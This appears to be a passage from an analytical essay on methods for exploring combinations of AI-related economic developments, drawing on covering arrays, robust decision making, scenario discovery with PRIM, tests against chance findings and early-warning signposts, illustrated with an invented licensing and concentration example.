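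The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the other seven.

| Changed value | Effect of C when A and B hold | Three-way term | The finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +35 | +20 | The list omits a large effect |
| All three: 35 instead of 55 | +15 | 0 | The list still omits an effect, but the pairs predict it |
| All three: 20 instead of 55 | 0 | −15 | Licensing makes no difference here |
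| A and B: 50 instead of 20 | +5 | −10 | Little is left |
| C alone: 45 instead of 30 | +35 | +35 | The list has the right direction and the wrong size |

The fourth row is the least obvious. The value of 20 for A and B assumes that open-weight models lower the price of agent work. If the owners of the computers collect the money instead, the index might be 50, and licensing would have little competition left to remove. The finding about licensing therefore depends on an assumption about who profits from cheap models, which people debating licensing might never mention.

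Small errors in the eight values affect the three-way term more than the effect of licensing when A and B hold. Suppose each value could be wrong by up to 5 points. The effect of licensing depends on only two values, so it must lie between 25 and 45. The three-way term depends on all eight, so it could be anything from −20 to +60. An analyst should report the rise from 20 to 55 as the finding, since the sign of the three-way term is uncertain.

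### Adding one development to the last

A common compromise is to start with one development and add the others in turn. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner consider faster productivity growth, greater income inequality, job displacement and a higher share of income for owners of capital. Dynan explains in a Harvard Griffin GSAS interview, *How AI Might Impact Economy and What Government Could Do About It*, that their four scenarios add one development at a time. This makes the scenarios easy to follow, and the economists use them to examine federal debt and policies that would work in several of them.

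The drawback is that each development's effect depends on when the author adds it. In the invented example, adding A, then B, then C moves the index by +20, −30 and +35. Adding C, then B, then A moves it by 0, 0 and +25. Both sequences end at 55, but licensing looks decisive in the first and irrelevant in the second. Four yes-or-no developments have 16 combinations, and such a sequence covers at most five of them. As a rough check, an author could repeat the sequence in reverse order.

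### Every triple in 13 cases

Software testers can't try every combination either, because programs have many settings. They use a *covering array*, a short list of cases that includes every pair of states, or every triple, at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, shows an array for ten on-off settings that includes every triple in 13 cases, only two more than a one-step analysis of ten developments needs. So few cases can be enough because each one contains 120 of the 960 triples of states.

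The larger the problem, the greater the share of combinations an analysis can skip. A panel of 34 switches has 17 billion possible settings, but 33 cases cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four.

NIST recommends this because few software faults involve many settings at once. In a distributed database at NASA, one setting alone was enough to trigger 67 per cent of failures. Combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93 per cent, and combinations of up to three for 98 per cent. None of the failures that NIST studied needed more than six settings, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports no exception since. Testing only pairs is not enough for important software, because it can miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more.

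Societies may not behave like software, which fails because of a few conditions that a programmer wrote down. A financial crisis, for example, may build up from dozens of small causes. The NIST results are a good reason to examine pairs and triples first, but they don't show that larger groups are safe to ignore.

The number of cases in a covering array grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where *n* is the number of developments, *v* is the number of states each can take, and *t* is the size of the groups to be covered. Adding developments therefore adds few cases compared with adding states to each one. Covering every triple among ten developments takes 151 cases when each has four states, compared with 13 when each has two.

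The states in the British scenarios of 2026 make 375 pairs. The five published scenarios contain 75 of those pairs, or a fifth. An array of 25 cases would contain all 375, before the team removed any contradictions. The team could describe each case in a paragraph and write full stories only for the ones that surprised them.

The harder part is working out what happens in each case. In software testing, Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem, and a thousand test inputs are of little use to a tester who doesn't know what the program should do with them. A tester can at least run the program and see whether it crashes, but a scenario team has to judge what the world would look like with, say, six particular developments and without four others. That is much harder than judging one development alone.

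A covering array can also reveal a surprising result without explaining it, because its cases differ in several ways at once. In the example with three developments, the four cases none, AB, AC and BC include every pair of states but miss the value of 55. The cases A, B, C and ABC also include every pair, and the 55 appears at ABC. An analyst who found it would then remove one development at a time. The index is 30 without agents, 60 without open-weight models and 20 without licensing. From these three extra judgements, the analyst can see that licensing raises the index from 20 to 55 when the other two developments are present.

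Kuhn and colleagues describe similar arrays for the order of events. Ten events can happen in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 of them are enough to include any three events in every possible sequence. Any order and its reverse are enough to cover every pair. An author could outline a scenario forwards and then backwards, skipping impossible reversals, and see whether the ending changes.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

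When a computer model can work out the consequences, each additional case takes little effort to analyze. *Robust decision making*, a method from RAND, uses such a model to test plans rather than to forecast. Analysts run each plan through thousands of combinations, find the conditions under which it fails, change the plan, and run it again.

Analysts often compare plans by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. Suppose a government can wait or can tax AI profits now. If the concentration index stays below 50, waiting costs nothing and the tax costs £5 billion. If the index reaches 50, waiting costs £40 billion and the tax costs £10 billion. The largest regret is £30 billion for waiting and £5 billion for the tax, so a cautious government would choose the tax. If officials care about the average cost instead, the tax is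 better whenever the chance of reaching 50 is above 5/35, or about 14 per cent. Officials may find it easier to agree on whether the chance is above 14 per cent than on the chance itself.

*Scenario discovery* is the search for the conditions under which a plan fails. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) uses "scenario" more narrowly than usual, to mean a set of conditions in which a policy performs poorly. A good set has high *coverage* (the share of all failures that it includes), high *density* (the share of its cases that are failures) and high *interpretability*, which usually means having few conditions.

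The invented example is small enough to search by hand. Waiting goes badly if the index reaches 50, which happens in three of the eight combinations: A, AC and ABC.

| Conditions | Combinations included | Failures among them | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Agents and licensing | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| Agents, no open-weight models | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |

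The last two rows together cover exactly the three failures. The government should therefore worry if agents do most software work and either strong open-weight models are missing or licensing hinders them. That sentence would be more useful to an official than eight separate stories.

With thousands of runs, analysts usually use an algorithm called PRIM, the patient rule induction method. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice, such as the runs with the highest oil prices. Each time, it picks the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs. A well-known set of runs concerns an American plan to get a quarter of electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, the plan costs too much in 89 of the 882 runs. PRIM finds six conditions that 45 runs meet, and the plan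 is too expensive in all 45. The density is therefore 100 per cent, but the coverage is only 51 per cent, so a planner who watched for these conditions would still miss almost half of the failures.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) argue in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* that scenario discovery has an advantage because it runs all the uncertainties through a model first and drops the unimportant ones afterwards. Most scenario teams start by reducing a long list of uncertainties to a few drivers, and lose surprising combinations as a result. The Centre for Future Generations also reduced its list first, cutting 25 developments to nine before examining any combination. It had no model that could run all 25, and no one else who studies AI's effect on politics has one either.

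RAND has applied the method to the economy, which is easier to model. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The futures differ in how fast automation proceeds, how much it improves productivity and how much tasks depend on one another. The model separates *horizontal* automation, which takes over work that people do, from *vertical* automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out.

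All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whether the aim was growth or less inequality. They differed on whether to encourage horizontal automation too, and the better choice depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help. Fewer combinations of technology and policy reach higher growth targets.

This meets several of the requirements better than the scenario sets do, because it measures income and inequality explicitly and states the conditions that change the answer. The advice on vertical automation still needs testing with a different model. When one policy performs best in every kind of future, the reason may be an equation that all the futures share, and varying the inputs can't reveal that.

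Other recent work on AI uses the idea without the computing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments that can't afford every preparation. It favours preparations that help in many futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 exercise in which 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations started with two scenarios for 2030 and worked back to actions worth taking in either. Two scenarios are a good start for a discussion, but an action that suits both could still fail in most other futures.

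### A large enough tree always yields a surprise

The main objection to searching combinations for interactions is that the search will produce results whether or not there is anything to find. Ten developments have 45 pairs and 120 triples. If an analyst tests each for an interaction at the usual 5 per cent level, about eight of the 165 will pass by chance even if no real interaction exists. Anyone who has promised a counterintuitive result can then pick the most striking of the eight and write a causal story for it, since people are good at explaining patterns after seeing them.

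Expert judgements have the same problem. Suppose the effects of ten developments simply add up, with no interactions, but each judgement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimated interaction for a pair combines four judgements, so its standard deviation is 10 points. The largest of the 45 estimates will typically be around 20 points, positive or negative. An interaction of −25, like the one between agents and open-weight models, would hardly stand out if an analyst had found it by searching all 45 pairs.

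The objection is therefore correct about surprises in general, but it is much weaker against a surprise that passes tests that chance findings usually fail.

The easiest test is to repeat the search. Kwakkel (2018) warns in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* that PRIM tends to overfit, picking up accidents of a particular set of runs. Analysts can rerun it on random parts of the data and count how often each condition reappears. In Kwakkel's example, which has the same inputs as the renewable energy study, the condition on the price of backup biomass reappeared 70 per cent of the time when the new result had to match the original coverage, and every time when it had to match the density. For the responsiveness of demand to prices, the figures were 50 and 80 per cent, so a planner should trust that condition less.

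Kwakkel also describes a separate test for each condition. Suppose that half of the runs fail before the algorithm adds a condition, and that 16 of the 20 runs that meet the condition fail. If the condition were irrelevant, the chance of 16 or more failures would be about 0.6 per cent. The chance of 12 or more would be about 25 per cent, so if only 12 runs failed, the analyst should drop the condition. Statisticians call this probability a *quasi-p-value*, because the algorithm chose the condition from many candidates, which makes the true chance of a false finding higher.

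*Expect the Unexpected*, by van Leeuwen and Ukkonen, criticises the common practice of calling a pattern real if it differs from a random subset of the data. A search returns the best of thousands of subsets, which will nearly always look better than a random one. An analyst can apply a stricter test by shuffling the outcomes among the runs, which breaks any real link with the inputs, and repeating the whole search a thousand times. The original finding should be stronger than the best result in at least 950 of those searches.

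Analysts can also test the method on a problem with a known answer. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) replaced the simulation with simple geometric shapes and proposed adding inputs that have no effect, to see whether an algorithm still finds the shape. A scenario team could do the same by including a few developments that clearly can't matter, such as a change in an AI company's logo. If the method then lists the logo change as a condition for a war, the team has little reason to trust the other conditions it lists.

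A team of experts working without a model can split into two groups. The first looks for surprises, and the second judges the cells the first has flagged, mixed with some ordinary ones, without knowing which are which. If the second group also puts the index near 20 without licensing and near 55 with it, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Both groups should agree on the outcome measure and on what counts as a surprise before they start.

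None of these tests can catch a false assumption. For example, shuffling the runs of the Stanford model of cascading risks would probably confirm its researchers' assumption that there is no recovery. Examining the causal account is more useful than statistics for finding that kind of error, and the best critic is somebody who knows how economies recover and has no stake in the scenario.

### When to stop branching

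Kuhn and colleagues suggest a rule for when to stop testing software. The tester starts with pairs, then tries triples, then larger groups. When a level reveals no new faults, the tester tries one more level if resources allow, then stops. The rule makes sense for software because each level revealed fewer faults than the one before.

For a scenario team, the equivalent of a fault is a combination of developments that would change a decision. In the invented example, estimating from pairs alone gives an index of 35 when all three developments happen. That is below the danger level of 50, so a government that stopped there would wait. The actual index for the triple is 55, so the government should tax. A government following the rule would have gone on to examine the triple, because the pair of agents and licensing already reaches 60, which makes waiting a mistake.

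The rule can end the analysis too early if effects appear only past a threshold, so a team should still examine any larger group of shocks that draws on the same reserve.

A second reason to stop is that another round would cost more than its expected benefit, which is the chance that it changes the decision multiplied by the gain from the better decision. If a round has a 2 per cent chance of saving £5 million, it is worth up to £100,000. A team can estimate the chance of a changed decision by testing combinations drawn at random. If 60 random combinations leave the decision unchanged, the team can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of all combinations would change it. That 5 per cent could still include the worst combination, so this check works better for routine choices than for protection against disaster.

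Many branches will never affect a decision, so a team can leave them out from the start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions tied to a choice, such as how a different investment or diplomatic strategy would change when a capability is expected to arrive.

### Signs that tell the branches apart

Even a well-tested finding is of little use to officials who can't tell which branch the world is on. A good early sign is much more likely on one branch than on the other. In the invented example, the revenue of the largest AI companies could rise with or without licensing, so it is a poor sign. The price of an hour of agent work, compared with the cost of the computing behind it, is a better one. Suppose the price has an 80 per cent chance of staying far above the cost if licensing has removed the competition, and a 20 per cent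 chance if it hasn't. Seeing such a price then multiplies the odds of the branch without competition by four.

Several recent studies of AI and the economy look for signs like this. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) compares people who are patient, excited or alarmed about AI and jobs. It identifies where they disagree, such as on how fast AI will create new work, and turns those disagreements into indicators for policymakers to track. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) traces the differences between growth forecasts, which range from stagnation to explosive growth, to three assumptions. Each assumption implies predictions that people can already test.

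Each sign also needs an action chosen in advance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* advises governments to revisit their plans whenever conditions reach signposts agreed on beforehand. In the example, a government could decide now that it will introduce the tax if, a year after the licensing rules take effect, agent work still costs more than twice as much as the computing it uses. If it waits until then to choose the threshold, the companies that profit from the high price will have a year to argue for a different threshold.
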